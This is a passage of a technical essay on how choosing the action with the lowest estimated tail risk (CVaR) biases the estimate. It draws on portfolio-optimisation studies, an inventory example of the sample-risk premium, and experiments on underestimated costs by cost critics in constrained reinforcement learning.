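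If noise inflates every action's estimate by the same amount, the order of the actions does not change. Van Hasselt and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning agents, which would prefer the same actions if their value estimates were uniformly too high. *Averaged-DQN* (2016), which introduces a method for reducing the variance of such estimates, includes the same argument but reports that the bias is uneven in practice. Inflation is also uneven whenever some actions have steadier costs or noisier records than others.

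With unlimited records and no action-wide error, the identity implies that the agent picks c over the best action b only if C_c plus c's inflation is at most C_b plus b's inflation. The regret therefore cannot exceed b's inflation minus c's. Suppose the outcome noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 for one action and 0.3 for another, and both have true costs with a standard deviation of 1. Their inflations at α = 0.95 are then 0.58 and 0.09, so the agent could reject the first action even if its true tail cost were almost 0.49 lower. In that case, the agent would overestimate the second action's tail cost by 0.09, but its regret would be almost 0.49.

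#### More data can make the choice worse

Uneven inflation leads a well-informed agent to avoid actions that are merely hard to evaluate. Suppose action A has exact records and action B has outcome noise of 0.5. The true costs of both have a standard deviation of 1, but B's mean is lower by 0.15, so its true tail cost is also lower by 0.15. Noise inflates B's estimated tail cost by 0.24, so the agent chooses A even though B is better.

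| Records of each action | Agent picks the worse action A | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | 63% | 0.095 |
| 1,900 | 86% | 0.130 |
| 19,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.150 |

With 190 records, chance variation in the estimates still makes the agent choose B more than a third of the time. As this variation shrinks, the agent chooses A more often, because its comparison favours A. More records of the same quality therefore increase the regret, while the error in the reported number for A approaches zero. An agent that checked only whether its reports matched later outcomes would not detect the problem.

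#### When hard-to-evaluate actions win

An agent with few records may still choose an action with noisy records, especially if there are many such actions. Suppose again that A has exact records, and that another action has the same true cost distribution but outcome noise of 0.5. With 190 records each, the noisy action has the lower estimate in only 18% of cases. But if the agent compares A with 99 such actions, one of them has the lowest estimate in 91% of cases. The errors vary widely enough that, among so many estimates, at least one is likely to fall below A's.

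This remains true if the noisy actions are worse. If each of the 99 has a true tail cost 0.2 above A's, the agent still picks one of them about 62% of the time, with an average regret of 0.12. With 19,000 records each, it would almost always pick A. With a small sample, the agent can therefore favour hard-to-evaluate actions that it would reject with a large one.

#### Comparing groups of actions

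According to *Averaged-DQN*, the selection bias is larger in situations where the available actions have similar values. This affects an agent that first finds the best action in each situation and then compares the situations. Suppose a ministry must choose between two sites for a flood defence. One site allows a single design and the other allows a hundred, all with the same true tail cost of 2.06. With 190 records per design and noise of 0.5, the estimate for the first site averages 2.28 and the lowest estimate for the second averages about 1.78.

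The sites are equally risky, but noise raises the estimated tail cost at the first, while at the second, selection lowers the estimate by more than noise raises it. The second site would still look better on average if every design there had a true tail cost 0.4 higher. The outcome noise is the same size throughout, so adjusting for noise alone would not make the comparison fair. The ministry would also have to allow for how many designs the engineers tried at each site.

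## Evidence from portfolio and inventory problems

An investor choosing among many assets has an unlimited number of actions, because each set of portfolio weights is a separate option. When researchers choose the distribution of returns, they can calculate the portfolio's true CVaR, or approximate it with a large simulation, and compare it with the estimate. In the problems below, the agent records every return and sale accurately, so no outcome noise inflates the estimates. The theory therefore predicts that the net bias is zero or negative, but doesn't predict its size.

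### Minimising CVaR over many assets

Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015), in *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, consider an investor with N assets and T past returns on each. All returns are independent draws from the same normal distribution, so the safest portfolio holds equal amounts of every asset. The investor does not know this, so she estimates the CVaR of every possible portfolio from the T observations and chooses the one with the lowest estimate. The weights must add up to her budget, but individual weights may be negative, which means she sells those assets short by borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later.

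Suppose the weights average 1. Since the returns are independent and equally variable, the true variance of a portfolio is proportional to its average squared weight, q₀. This is 1 for equal weights and higher for all others. For the chosen portfolio,

actual CVaR = √q₀ × lowest true CVaR

so √q₀ − 1 is the regret as a share of the lowest true CVaR.

To find q₀ and the estimated CVaR, Caccioli and colleagues use the replica method, which physicists developed for disordered materials. It gives averages over random samples when N and T are both large and have a fixed ratio r = N/T. The result is a set of three equations, which can be rewritten as

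r = Φ(a + d) − Φ(a)

α = average of Φ(x) for x between a and a + d

1/q₀ = {2(1 − α)ad + E[(Z − a)₊²] − E[(Z − a − d)₊²]}/r − 1

Here Z is a standard normal variable and Φ its distribution function. The quantity a is the chosen portfolio's VaR in the sample divided by √q₀, and d measures how strongly the portfolio's true risk reacts to a small shift in the returns. The first two equations determine a and d, and the third then gives q₀. The estimated CVaR is

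estimated CVaR = r/(d φ(z) √q₀) × lowest true CVaR

where φ is the normal density and z the normal quantile at α.

One step of the replica method has no rigorous proof for this problem. Caccioli and colleagues therefore also solved the investor's problem numerically for many random samples, and the results agreed with the equations even for portfolios of only 50 assets.

The two CVaR columns below come from solving the equations at α = 0.975, the level banking regulators have adopted. The other two columns are for an investor who minimises variance instead. All figures are percentages of the lowest true value available.

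| Observations per asset (T/N) | Minimum CVaR: estimated | Minimum CVaR: actual | Minimum variance: estimated standard deviation | Minimum variance: actual standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 95 | 105 | 99 | 101 |
| 35 | 90 | 110 | 99 | 101 |
| 12 | 74 | 125 | 96 | 104 |
| 5 | 53 | 146 | 89 | 112 |
| 3 | 35 | 188 | 82 | 122 |

An investor who uses a year of daily returns to pick the portfolio of 50 stocks with the lowest estimated CVaR has about five observations per stock. Her estimate is roughly half of the lowest CVaR that any portfolio can have, and her portfolio's true CVaR is 46% above that minimum, so her estimate is little more than a third of the true figure. In large portfolios these results vary little between samples, so almost every such investor underestimates her risk by a similar factor.

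Selection causes nearly all of this understatement. With 100 assets and 3,500 observations, small-sample bias would lower the estimate for one fixed portfolio by only about 0.1% of its CVaR. The estimate for the chosen portfolio is 18% below that portfolio's true CVaR and 10% below the lowest true CVaR.

#### How much noise would reverse the sign

The same equations show how much outcome noise would offset the selection bias. Suppose the true returns have standard deviation 1 and each recorded return also contains independent normal noise with standard deviation s. The recorded returns would still be independent and normal with equal variance, so the noise would multiply every estimated CVaR by √(1 + s²) and leave the chosen weights as uneven as before.

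The average estimate would match the actual CVaR only if s were about 0.47 with 72 observations per asset, 0.70 with 35 and 1.35 with 12. Closing prices of heavily traded shares are far more accurate than that, so an investor in such shares can expect to underestimate her risk. Noise this large is more plausible for assets that trade rarely, or for simulated damages like those of the town's flood defences.

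### When no minimum exists

As the number of observations per asset falls towards a critical value (very nearly two at α = 0.975), the estimated CVaR approaches zero while the actual CVaR grows without limit. Below that value, a large portfolio problem has no solution, because the investor can always find another portfolio with a lower estimated CVaR.

The cause is a riskless gain that exists only in the sample. Suppose share A returned 3%, −1% and 2% in three months, while share B returned 2%, −2% and 1%. A beat B by one percentage point every month. An investor with €100 who sold €1,000 of B short and put €1,100 into A would have gained €13, €9 and €12. Each further €1,000 she shifts from B to A adds €10 to every month in the sample, so she can make her estimated CVaR as negative as she likes. If A's advantage was luck, each shift also increases her true risk.

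If two independent assets are equally good, one beats the other every time in one out of 16 samples of five observations. With many assets, one combination may beat another in every observation even if no single asset beats another every time. *The instability of downside risk measures* (2008) describes such samples, in which the estimated CVaR has no minimum.

A lower α makes the problem worse. At α = 0.975, the problem arises only if the worst 2.5% of observations average a gain. At a lower α, the tail includes more ordinary months, so its average is more likely to be a gain, and the investor needs more observations per asset for a minimum to exist.

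The boundary does not depend on returns being normally distributed. In *Risk Minimization through Portfolio Replication*, Ciliberti and Mézard let volatility vary over time so that turbulent periods cluster, as they do in real markets. The boundary remained, and for α below 1 the investor needed more data than with constant volatility. In the limit where only the single worst loss counts, the threshold stayed at two observations per asset.

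These results, however, depend on unlimited short selling. Caccioli and colleagues note that banning it would keep the estimated CVaR from falling without limit, although the weights could still fluctuate widely between samples. Many institutions face limits on short selling, so the figures for three or five observations per asset overstate the effect on them.

### How much data an investor needs

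Caccioli and colleagues tabulate the number of observations per asset that keeps the actual CVaR within a given percentage of the lowest possible. These are some of their figures, rounded as in the original:

| Regret as share of the lowest true CVaR | α = 0.7 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.95 | α = 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 | 33 | 47 | 72 |
| 10% | 14 | 17 | 24 | 35 |
| 25% | 6 | 7 | 9 | 12 |

For 100 shares at α = 0.975, a regret of 10% requires 3,500 observations, or 14 years of daily returns, and a regret of 5% requires 7,200, or almost 29 years. Few investors would trust data that old, since companies and markets change. Lowering α to 0.7 uses twelve times as much of each sample for the tail, but reduces the number of observations required by less than two thirds.

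An investor who knows that returns are normal can fit a normal distribution instead of averaging the worst observations. She then needs only about 7 observations per asset for a regret of 10%, and 13 for 5%. Even in this favourable case, Caccioli and colleagues consider the required samples unrealistic for large institutional portfolios with weekly or monthly data.

They also simulated portfolios of 50 assets whose returns had heavier tails. With a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tails resemble those of a Pareto distribution with a = 3, a regret of 5% at α = 0.975 required roughly 266 observations per asset, about 3.7 times as many as in the normal case. For 50 shares, that is more than fifty years of daily returns.

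They conclude that nobody should use CVaR to optimise large portfolios without a way to stabilise the result. One objection is that CVaR is meant to measure the risk of a given portfolio, not to choose one. They reply that a limit on a risk measure easily becomes a target, because a bank that must keep its CVaR below a limit has a reason to look for portfolios with low estimated CVaR.

The example is also as unfavourable to optimisation as possible in one respect, because all the assets are equally good and the investor would do best to ignore the data and hold equal amounts of each. When assets differ, equal weights also have some regret, and the data may be worth using.

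### Variance as a simple comparison

For an investor who minimises variance, the corresponding formulas are much simpler. Varga-Haszonits, Caccioli and Kondor (2016), in *Replica approach to mean-variance portfolio optimization*, found that the estimated variance is the lowest true variance times 1 − N/T, and the actual variance is the lowest true variance divided by 1 − N/T. In large portfolios both barely vary between samples, so one can take square roots:

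estimated standard deviation = √(1 − N/T) × lowest true standard deviation

actual standard deviation = lowest true standard deviation/√(1 − N/T)

These factors hold for normal returns with any correlations between the assets, as long as no asset duplicates a combination of others.

Ordinary regression confirms both results. The return on any portfolio that uses the whole budget equals the return on one asset minus a weighted sum of the N − 1 differences between that return and the returns on the other assets. Choosing the minimum-variance weights is therefore a regression with N − 1 slopes and an intercept. A regression with N fitted numbers and T observations leaves an average squared residual of 1 − N/T times the true residual variance, which is the first result. For new observations, the textbook formula gives a variance of (T − 2)/(T − N − 1) times the true one. With 100 assets and 200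 observations, this factor is exactly 2, the same as 1/(1 − N/T), and for other large portfolios the two are almost equal.

With two observations per asset, the estimated standard deviation is 71% of the lowest possible and the actual one is 141%, so the investor bears twice the risk she reports. The estimate is therefore 71 percentage points too low. Regret accounts for 41 of those points, and the other 29 are the amount by which the estimate falls below the lowest possible standard deviation. The figures don't sum exactly because of rounding.

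If returns are normal with a mean of zero, CVaR is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. Minimising variance and minimising CVaR then have the same ideal solution, but the variance estimate uses all observations, while the CVaR estimate uses mainly those in the tail. To keep the regret at 10%, the investor needs about 6 observations per asset to minimise variance and 35 to minimise CVaR at α = 0.975. The variance problem also has a solution whenever there is more than one observation per asset. The comparison shows how much of the error comes from the scarcity of tail data, but it does not make variance the better measure of a heavy-tailed risk.

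### Five stock indices in simulation

Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009), in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, studied a much smaller problem, with five assets. They used the means and covariances of 299 monthly returns on five US stock indices to generate artificial histories of 50, 200 or 400 months. For each history, they found the portfolio with the lowest estimated CVaR at α = 0.99, then calculated its true CVaR from the model that generated the history.

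They used three models. In one, returns are normally distributed. In the other two, a shock hits all five indices together in 5% of months. The size of the shock follows an exponential distribution in one of these models and a heavier, Pareto-type distribution in the other. The table shows the lowest and highest values over 50 simulated histories, as a percentage of the money invested.

| Returns | Months | Minimum CVaR: estimated | Minimum CVaR: true | Minimum variance: true CVaR |
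|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 1.7–3.8 | 4.7–7.2 | 4.7–5.6 |
| Normal | 200 | 3.1–4.9 | 4.7–6.6 | 4.6–4.8 |
| Normal | 400 | 3.8–5.0 | 4.6–5.6 | 4.6–4.7 |
| Exponential shocks | 50 | 1.9–47.1 | 22.0–111.2 | 23.0–23.9 |
| Exponential shocks | 400 | 12.4–34.4 | 21.9–28.8 | 23.4–23.8 |
| Pareto-type shocks | 50 | 2.6–6.9 | 10.4–27.6 | 9.9–21.5 |
| Pareto-type shocks | 400 | 5.6–9.5 | 9.9–11.8 | 9.8–15.8 |

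With normal returns and 50 months of data, even the highest estimate lies below the lowest true CVaR, so the investor underestimated her risk in all 50 histories. With Pareto-type shocks, the same is true after 400 months, or more than 33 years. At α = 0.99, the tail of a 50-month history is half an observation, so the estimated CVaR is the loss in the worst month, and the investor picks the portfolio whose worst month was the mildest.

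Lim and colleagues also separated the effect of choosing from the small-sample shortfall. They drew portfolios at random in the normal model and compared each one's estimated CVaR with its true CVaR. The estimates were slightly too low, as expected from the small-sample shortfall. For the optimised portfolios, the estimates were generally much further below the true values.

Exponential shocks give a less uniform result. About 8% of 50-month histories contain no shock, and an investor who has seen none will report a very low CVaR. But a history with unusually severe shocks can lead to an overestimate, and with 400 months the highest estimate exceeds every true value. In this model the random part of the shock is the same for all five indices, so every portfolio bears it in full. All portfolios therefore share most of any error about its size, and the investor cannot select for that shared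 error by changing the weights.

In the normal model, minimising variance led to a lower and much more predictable true CVaR than minimising CVaR did. With Pareto-type shocks, it had only a slight advantage at 50 months of data. At 400 months, the highest true CVaR was lower for the investor who minimised CVaR, evidently because there was more tail data. Lim and colleagues consider 50 months the most realistic case, because investors seldom use data older than five years.

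The investor still underestimated CVaR when Lim and colleagues supplied the true mean returns and required an expected return of 0.4% a month, so errors in estimating the mean do not explain the underestimates. With normally distributed returns and 50 months of data, the estimated CVaR was between 1.7% and 5.9%, while the true CVaR was between 6.2% and 9.4%.

### Realised risk in market data

The true CVaR of real returns is unknown, so researchers measure the losses that follow the investor's choice. *Minimizing Shortfall* (2011) reports that in US data, portfolios chosen for low CVaR or low variance had a lower realised CVaR at α = 0.95 than the market as a whole.

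*Measuring the risk or reducing it, that is the question* (2026) compares several strategies at α = 0.99, including equal weights, minimum variance and minimum CVaR. In each of six comparisons, with 5, 10 or 20 assets and two settings of the strategies, the minimum-CVaR portfolio had a realised CVaR 2% to 12% below that of equal weights and 4% to 9% above that of the minimum-variance portfolio. Optimisation therefore improved on equal weights, unlike in Caccioli and colleagues' example, where equal weights were ideal. But an investor seeking the lowest CVaR would have done better to minimise variance, as in most of Lim and colleagues' simulations.

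These comparisons measure the quality of the choice, not the net bias. Measuring the net bias would require comparing each portfolio's estimated CVaR with its own later losses, and even that test would be imperfect. Realised CVaR at α = 0.99 depends on the worst 1% of later returns, so it also tends to be too low in small samples, which would make the underestimate look smaller than it is. A change in the market between the two periods could shift the difference in either direction. The clearest evidence on the size of the net bias therefore comes from solved models and simulations.

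### The extra tail risk of learning from a sample

The chosen action depends on the sample, and this can add to the tail risk of the whole procedure even when the agent never makes a bad choice. Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, consider a firm that repeats the same kind of decision many times, such as a retailer that sets order quantities from past sales. Each time it draws a new sample, chooses an action and then incurs a cost. They pool all these costs and take the CVaR of the pooled distribution. Its excess over the lowest true CVaR of any fixed action has two parts:

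pooled CVaR − C_b = (average of C_c − C_b) + (pooled CVaR − average of C_c)

As before, C_b is the lowest true tail cost and C_c is the true tail cost of the chosen action. Besbes and Rieger call the first bracket the expected post-sample regret, which is the average of what we have called regret so far. The second bracket is the *sample-risk premium*, which cannot be negative because the CVaR of a mixture is at least the average of the separate CVaRs.

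#### A premium without a bad choice

In their example, α is 0.5 and the agent chooses between two actions. The safe action always costs 1. The risky action costs 2 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise, so the worst half of its outcomes is split equally between costs of 2 and 0. Both actions therefore have a CVaR of 1, so neither choice is wrong.

Suppose the agent looks at the first observation in its sample of the uncertain outcome. If it is the costly one, the agent takes the safe action, and otherwise the risky one. The costs then have the following probabilities:

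| Cost | How it arises | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Risky action, costly outcome | 3/16 |
| 1 | Safe action | 4/16 |
| 0 | Risky action, harmless outcome | 9/16 |

The worst half contains all the 2s, all the 1s and one of the nine sixteenths with a cost of 0, so its mean is (3 × 2 + 4 × 1 + 1 × 0)/8 = 1.25. The expected post-sample regret is zero and the premium is 0.25.

The pooled tail is worse because it need not contain the worst half of each action's outcomes. It includes all the costs of the safe action and fewer of the risky action's harmless outcomes. The best reserve is 1 for the safe action and 0 for the risky one, but the pooled CVaR uses a single reserve for both.

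#### Why this is not selection bias

The sample-risk premium is a difference between two true quantities, whereas selection bias is an error in an estimate. If the agent in the example knew that both actions have a CVaR of exactly 1, it would report 1 every time. Its net bias and regret would both be zero, but the premium would still be 0.25.

An auditor could nevertheless mistake one for the other. Suppose the auditor pools the costs from many such decisions, finds a CVaR of 1.25 and compares it with the average reported CVaR of 1. It looks as if the agents had understated their risk by a fifth, though every report was exact. In general,

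average reported CVaR − pooled CVaR = net bias − sample-risk premium

To isolate the net bias, the auditor has to compare each report with the true CVaR of the action it refers to.

Which quantity matters depends on who bears the cost. A town that has already chosen its flood defence faces the tail cost of that design. Someone who must approve a decision rule before seeing any data, and who cares about its worst single outcomes, should include the premium. The CVaR of a retailer's total cost over thousands of products is a different quantity again, because many independent losses would partly offset one another.

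#### How large the premium is

As in the derivation of the small-sample shortfall, a reserve that misses an action's VaR by h costs about f h²/(2(1 − α)) more than the best one, where f is the density of the cost at the VaR. The VaR of the chosen action changes from sample to sample, while the pooled CVaR allows only one reserve, so

premium ≈ f/(2(1 − α)) × variance of the chosen action's VaR

The premium shrinks at the same rate as the expected post-sample regret as the sample grows, but it can be far larger. In one of Besbes and Rieger's cases, with a squared-error cost and a heavy-tailed outcome at α = 0.99, the ratio of premium to post-sample regret tends to about 3,900.

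Such limits are a poor guide to ordinary samples. Besbes and Rieger simulated squared-error costs at α = 0.95 with 12,000 samples of each size. For a truncated exponential outcome, the premium made up 74% of the total regret with 100 records and 85% with 1,600. For a truncated lognormal outcome, which has a much heavier tail, it made up about 93% at both sizes. In the lognormal case, the premium was 14 times the post-sample regret, far below the limiting ratio of 418.

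Their inventory example does not need simulation. A shop buys goods at half the selling price, demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and unsold goods are worthless. At α = 0.9 the best order is 0.05, which yields an average profit of 0.0125 in the worst 10% of outcomes. A shop that doesn't know the distribution orders the amount with the lowest estimated CVaR, which here is the 5th percentile of its recorded demand.

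| Records | Expected post-sample regret | Sample-risk premium | Premium's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.0023 | 0.0074 | 76% |
| 430 | 0.0006 | 0.0046 | 89% |
| 1,630 | 0.0001 | 0.0026 | 95% |
| 6,430 | 0.00004 | 0.0013 | 97% |

With 110 records, the average profit in the pooled tail is 0.0027 instead of 0.0125, and the premium accounts for about three quarters of the difference. The premium also shrinks more slowly than in the squared-error examples, as 1/√n instead of 1/n. Whenever demand covers the order, the shop's profit depends only on the size of the order. The VaR lies exactly at this profit, so a small change in the order moves all of these outcomes at once.

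When several actions are equally good, more records may not reduce the premium. In the two-action example, the premium stays at 0.25 for any sample size if the agent chooses based only on its first observation. If the agent always took the same action instead, the premium would be zero.

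## Evidence from reinforcement learning agents

Unlike an investor who chooses a portfolio once from a fixed set of records, a reinforcement learning agent chooses an action at every step. It bases its cost estimate for each step on its estimates for later steps, so an error in one estimate can spread to others. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent tries to maximize reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. The part of the agent that predicts future cost is called the *cost critic*.

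Most of the cost critics in the experiments below predict average cost rather than tail cost. Mean-zero noise in individual outcomes inflates CVaR but leaves the average unchanged. These experiments can therefore test the effect of selection, but not whether the inflation from noise outweighs it.

### How a cost critic learns from its own predictions

Let Q(s, a) be the critic's prediction of total future cost if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. A cost that lies t steps ahead counts with weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The agent could wait until the end of an episode to see the total, but this would be slow. Instead, after each step it computes a target

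target = c + γQ(s′, a′)

from the cost c that it has just incurred and the critic's prediction for the next state s′ and action a′. It then moves Q(s, a) a little towards this target. The prediction for one state thus becomes training data for the states that lead to it.

In Q-learning, one of the simplest methods of this kind, a cost-minimising agent uses the action with the lowest predicted cost in s′ as a′. If the predictions contain mean-zero errors, the lowest one is too low on average, and the prediction for the earlier state inherits the underestimate. At the state before that, the agent takes another minimum and adds a further underestimate. If each minimum adds m, the critic's total underestimate B eventually satisfies B = γ(B + m), so

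B = γm/(1 − γ)

Suppose every step costs 1 and γ is 0.99, so the true discounted total is 100. The agent has three equally good actions in every state, and its predictions have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each minimum is then too low by 0.085 on average, and the estimated total is too low by 8.4. This example is pessimistic because all actions are equally good everywhere and the errors never average out.

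Many agents use the average prediction over the actions their policy would take, instead of the minimum. Mean-zero errors cancel in this average if the policy is unrelated to them. But the agent has usually adjusted its policy to lower the same critic's predictions, so the policy favours actions whose predicted costs are too low. This makes the average too low, and the underestimate spreads to earlier states as before.

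### Estimated and true costs during training

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared predicted with true costs for two established methods. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) changes the policy in small steps that should raise the reward while keeping the cost within the limit. PID Lagrangian subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward and adjusts the penalty rate with a feedback controller. The tasks included driving a simulated robot past hazards to a goal and making a simulated body run under a speed limit.

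Gao and colleagues estimated the true cost by running the current policy for 1,000 episodes and averaging the discounted costs. The critics' predictions were consistently too low for both methods and across environments. Gao and colleagues plot the gap over the course of training and call it significant, but do not report its size numerically for each environment. Chance error in the true-cost estimates is unlikely to explain the gap, since the average of 1,000 independent episodes has a standard deviation about 3% as large as that of a single episode.

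#### Does the noisy minimum explain the gap?

Gao and colleagues offer two arguments to explain the underestimates. The first, the inequality for a noisy minimum, fits Q-learning. But the standard critic update they describe contains no minimum, so the inequality does not directly explain the results for CPO and PID Lagrangian.

The second argument concerns agents that improve their policy in small steps. Let π̂ be the policy after a step that lowers the critic's predicted cost, and π the policy after a step that lowers the true cost. Write Q̂ for predicted and Q* for true cost. Then, on average,

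Q̂(π̂) ≤ Q̂(π) ≤ Q*(π) ≤ Q*(π̂)

The first inequality holds because the agent chose π̂ to lower the predicted cost, and the last because π lowers the true cost. The middle one rests on the assumption that the critic does not overestimate the cost of π on average. Gao and colleagues take this argument from TD3, an algorithm that counters overestimated rewards, and attribute the assumed bias to unavoidable noise in the critic. Zero-mean noise would only make the two middle terms equal, but the conclusion would still follow.

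The argument has the same structure as the earlier proof for a single choice, with π in place of the truly best action. Like that proof, it can fail if the prediction for π starts out too high. It also covers only steps that aim to lower cost, which these agents take mainly when they have exceeded the limit.

#### A critic that lags behind its policy

A critic can also underestimate cost because the policy changes faster than the critic learns. Suppose the policy's true cost rises by 0.1 with each update, and each update closes 5% of the gap between the prediction and the truth. The prediction then settles 1.9 below the true cost. Selection does not cause this gap, which would also appear if the agent had only one action in each state and the environment became more dangerous. A new critic whose first predictions are near zero will also underestimate cost until information about later costs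 has propagated back to earlier states.

Unlike selection bias, the error from lag changes sign when costs fall. If the true cost declined by 0.1 per update, the same critic's estimate would be 1.9 too high. Freezing the policy and continuing to train the critic on fresh episodes would remove a gap due to lag, but it would eventually remove selection bias too. A second run that started from an independently trained critic could separate the two, because selection favours actions that the original critic underestimated, and the independent critic should not share that error. Gao and colleagues report neither test, so the cause of their gap remains uncertain.

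### What an added cost does to violations

Gao and colleagues' method, MICE, stores states where the previous policy incurred a cost. When the agent enters a new state, MICE compares it with the ten most similar stored states and adds a cost that grows with the similarity. The weight on this added cost rises when the critic's predictions are below the costs in sampled episodes and falls when they are above. A separate factor makes the added cost fade as training continues.

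With MICE, the predicted costs were much higher than with the other methods, and their gap to the true cost approached zero. The agents violated their limits much less often in the navigation tasks and stayed within them throughout training in the running tasks. Their rewards were similar to or better than those of the other methods.

The extra cost also works like a stricter limit, so the reduction in violations doesn't prove that underestimates had caused them. In the paper's upper bound on the cost of the updated policy, the limit d becomes d − I, where I is the expected discounted extra cost. An agent with a perfect critic would also exceed a limit of 25 less often if it aimed for 22. The smaller gap doesn't identify the cause of the bias either, because MICE uses measured costs to correct the predictions, which reduces errors from lag as well as from selection.

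An experiment by Gao and colleagues shows that raising the predictions is not enough. They replaced MICE's memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Rewards fell, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3. A constant raises every prediction equally, whereas MICE adds more near known hazards.

Gao and colleagues also trained two cost critics and used the higher prediction, whereas TD3 uses the lower of two predictions for rewards. This reduced the underestimates in two navigation tasks but did not eliminate them. They attribute the remaining underestimates to the remaining correlation between the critics. Correlation weakens this remedy as much as it weakens selection bias. When the correlation is 0.9, taking the higher of two predictions adds only about a third as much as it would with independent errors. Lag could also explain the remaining underestimates, since two critics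 that are equally far behind the policy both predict costs that are too low.

### Agents that learn from stored experience

An off-policy agent learns partly from actions that earlier versions of its policy took. This reduces the new data it needs, but the critic has to predict costs for a policy that differs from the one that produced the records. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compared the cost predictions of one such agent, SAC-Lagrangian, with estimates of the true cost from running the current policy for 100 episodes. On both example tasks, the predictions were far too low and the agent complied poorly with its cost limit.

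SAC-Lagrangian maximises predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost. It raises the penalty rate λ when the predicted cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. Wu and colleagues attribute the bias in predicted cost to taking the minimum of noisy estimates, and to the critic learning from its own predictions, which spreads the error. But the agent minimises cost alone only when λ is very large. When λ is smaller, errors in the predicted reward also affect which action it chooses.

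Suppose the agent chooses among ten equally good actions, and its predictions of reward and cost have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The chosen action's predicted cost is then too low by 1.54λ/√(1 + λ²) on average:

| Penalty rate λ | Average underestimate of cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 1.46 |
| Very large | 1.54 |

The more heavily the agent penalises cost, the more it favours actions whose cost it underestimates. This may lead it to lower the penalty weight λ too early. If the limit is 25, the true cost 28 and the predicted cost 22, the agent lowers λ when it should raise it. Even an error that is equal for all actions can do harm, because it can change whether the predicted cost is within the limit.

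#### An upper bound from several critics

Wu and colleagues replace the single cost critic with an ensemble of networks that start from different random weights and learn from the same data. The agent uses

upper bound = mean prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions

Suppose six critics predict costs of 18, 19, 20, 20, 21 and 22, while the true cost is 25 and the limit is 22. The mean prediction is 20 and the standard deviation is 1.29. The agent compares the limit with an upper bound, which is the mean plus k standard deviations. It raises its penalty on cost if k = 2, since the bound is then 22.6, but if k = 0.5 the bound is only 20.6 and the agent lowers the penalty even though the true cost is over the limit.

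This formula resembles the CVaR of a normally distributed cost, but its standard deviation measures how much the critics disagree about the average cost, not how much the cost varies between episodes. If the critics learned the average perfectly, the bound would equal that average, even for an action with a very costly tail.

With k = 2, the bound turned the underestimates into overestimates. The full method, called CAL, uses k = 0.5 in most tasks and adds a second penalty that steadies the policy near the limit. In two tasks, the overestimate approached zero as the critics' estimates converged. Without the margin (k = 0), the agents violated their limits much more often, and in two tasks they had not learned to comply by the end of training. Removing the margin gives more direct evidence that it makes behaviour safer than comparing whole methods would, although a margin can reduce violations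 whatever caused the bias.

The method cannot detect an error that all the critics share. In a task where a robot must press buttons while avoiding obstacles, the bound did not exceed the true cost early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to costs being rare in that task and therefore hard to learn. Critics that have seen few costs can all predict low values, and the margin then stays small because their predictions are similar.

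Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on an advertising platform, where the agent bid on behalf of advertisers and had to meet their return-on-investment targets. In the fourth week, CAL missed the target in 17.3% of cases, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods. This result shows that the whole method can perform well outside a simulator, but it does not measure the accuracy of the cost predictions.

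#### Learning without new data

An agent that keeps acting while it learns can partly correct its underestimates. If it takes an action because the predicted cost is too low, it incurs the true cost and can learn from it. An offline agent learns only from a fixed dataset, so it gets no such feedback. It may settle on an action that rarely appears in the dataset and never discover that the prediction was wrong.

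In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) therefore apply the same kind of upper bound offline, with four critics and k = 2. They also add a term to the critic's training that pushes predicted costs up. They train a separate generative model to imitate the behaviour in the dataset and penalise the agent for departing from it.

In four running tasks, the resulting agents had normalised costs between 0 and 0.89, where values below 1 are within the limit. Agents that only imitated the dataset had costs between 4.4 and 19. But Guo and colleagues do not compare the predictions with true costs or test the method without the bound. The low costs could therefore come from the bound, the upward push in training, the penalty for unfamiliar behaviour or the rule for balancing reward against cost.

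### A critic designed to avoid overestimates

In *Safety Modulation*, Zhang and Guo (2025) are concerned about the opposite error, overestimating cost. Their agent multiplies each reward by a weight that depends on the cost so far in the episode plus the critic's prediction of future cost. The weight is 0.89 when this total is 2 below the limit, 0 at the limit, and −2 when the total is 1 above it. An overestimate of 3 can therefore turn a nearly full reward into a penalty twice the size of the original reward, which would discourage the agent from useful and safe behaviour.

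To prevent this, Zhang and Guo add a penalty of 0.1 times the squared prediction to the critic's training error. They also cap the predicted cost at the limit. The squared penalty alone makes the best prediction equal to the target divided by 1.1, or 9% too low. Since the target contains the critic's next prediction, which is also too low, the errors accumulate. For a constant cost c per step, the prediction settles where

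Q = (c + γQ)/1.1, or Q = c/(1.1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this is about 9% of the true value c/(1 − γ). An average cost of 0.025 per step adds up to the limit of 25 over 1,000 steps. At that rate, the true discounted cost is 2.5, but the critic predicts about 0.23. This calculation assumes the critic can fit any value and trains until its predictions stop changing.

Despite this potential for severe underestimates, the agents kept their costs close to the limit in six tasks. One likely reason is that the weight also includes the actual cost so far, which rises during an episode regardless of the critic's predictions. The agent can therefore respond as it approaches the limit, even if the critic underestimates the cost still to come.

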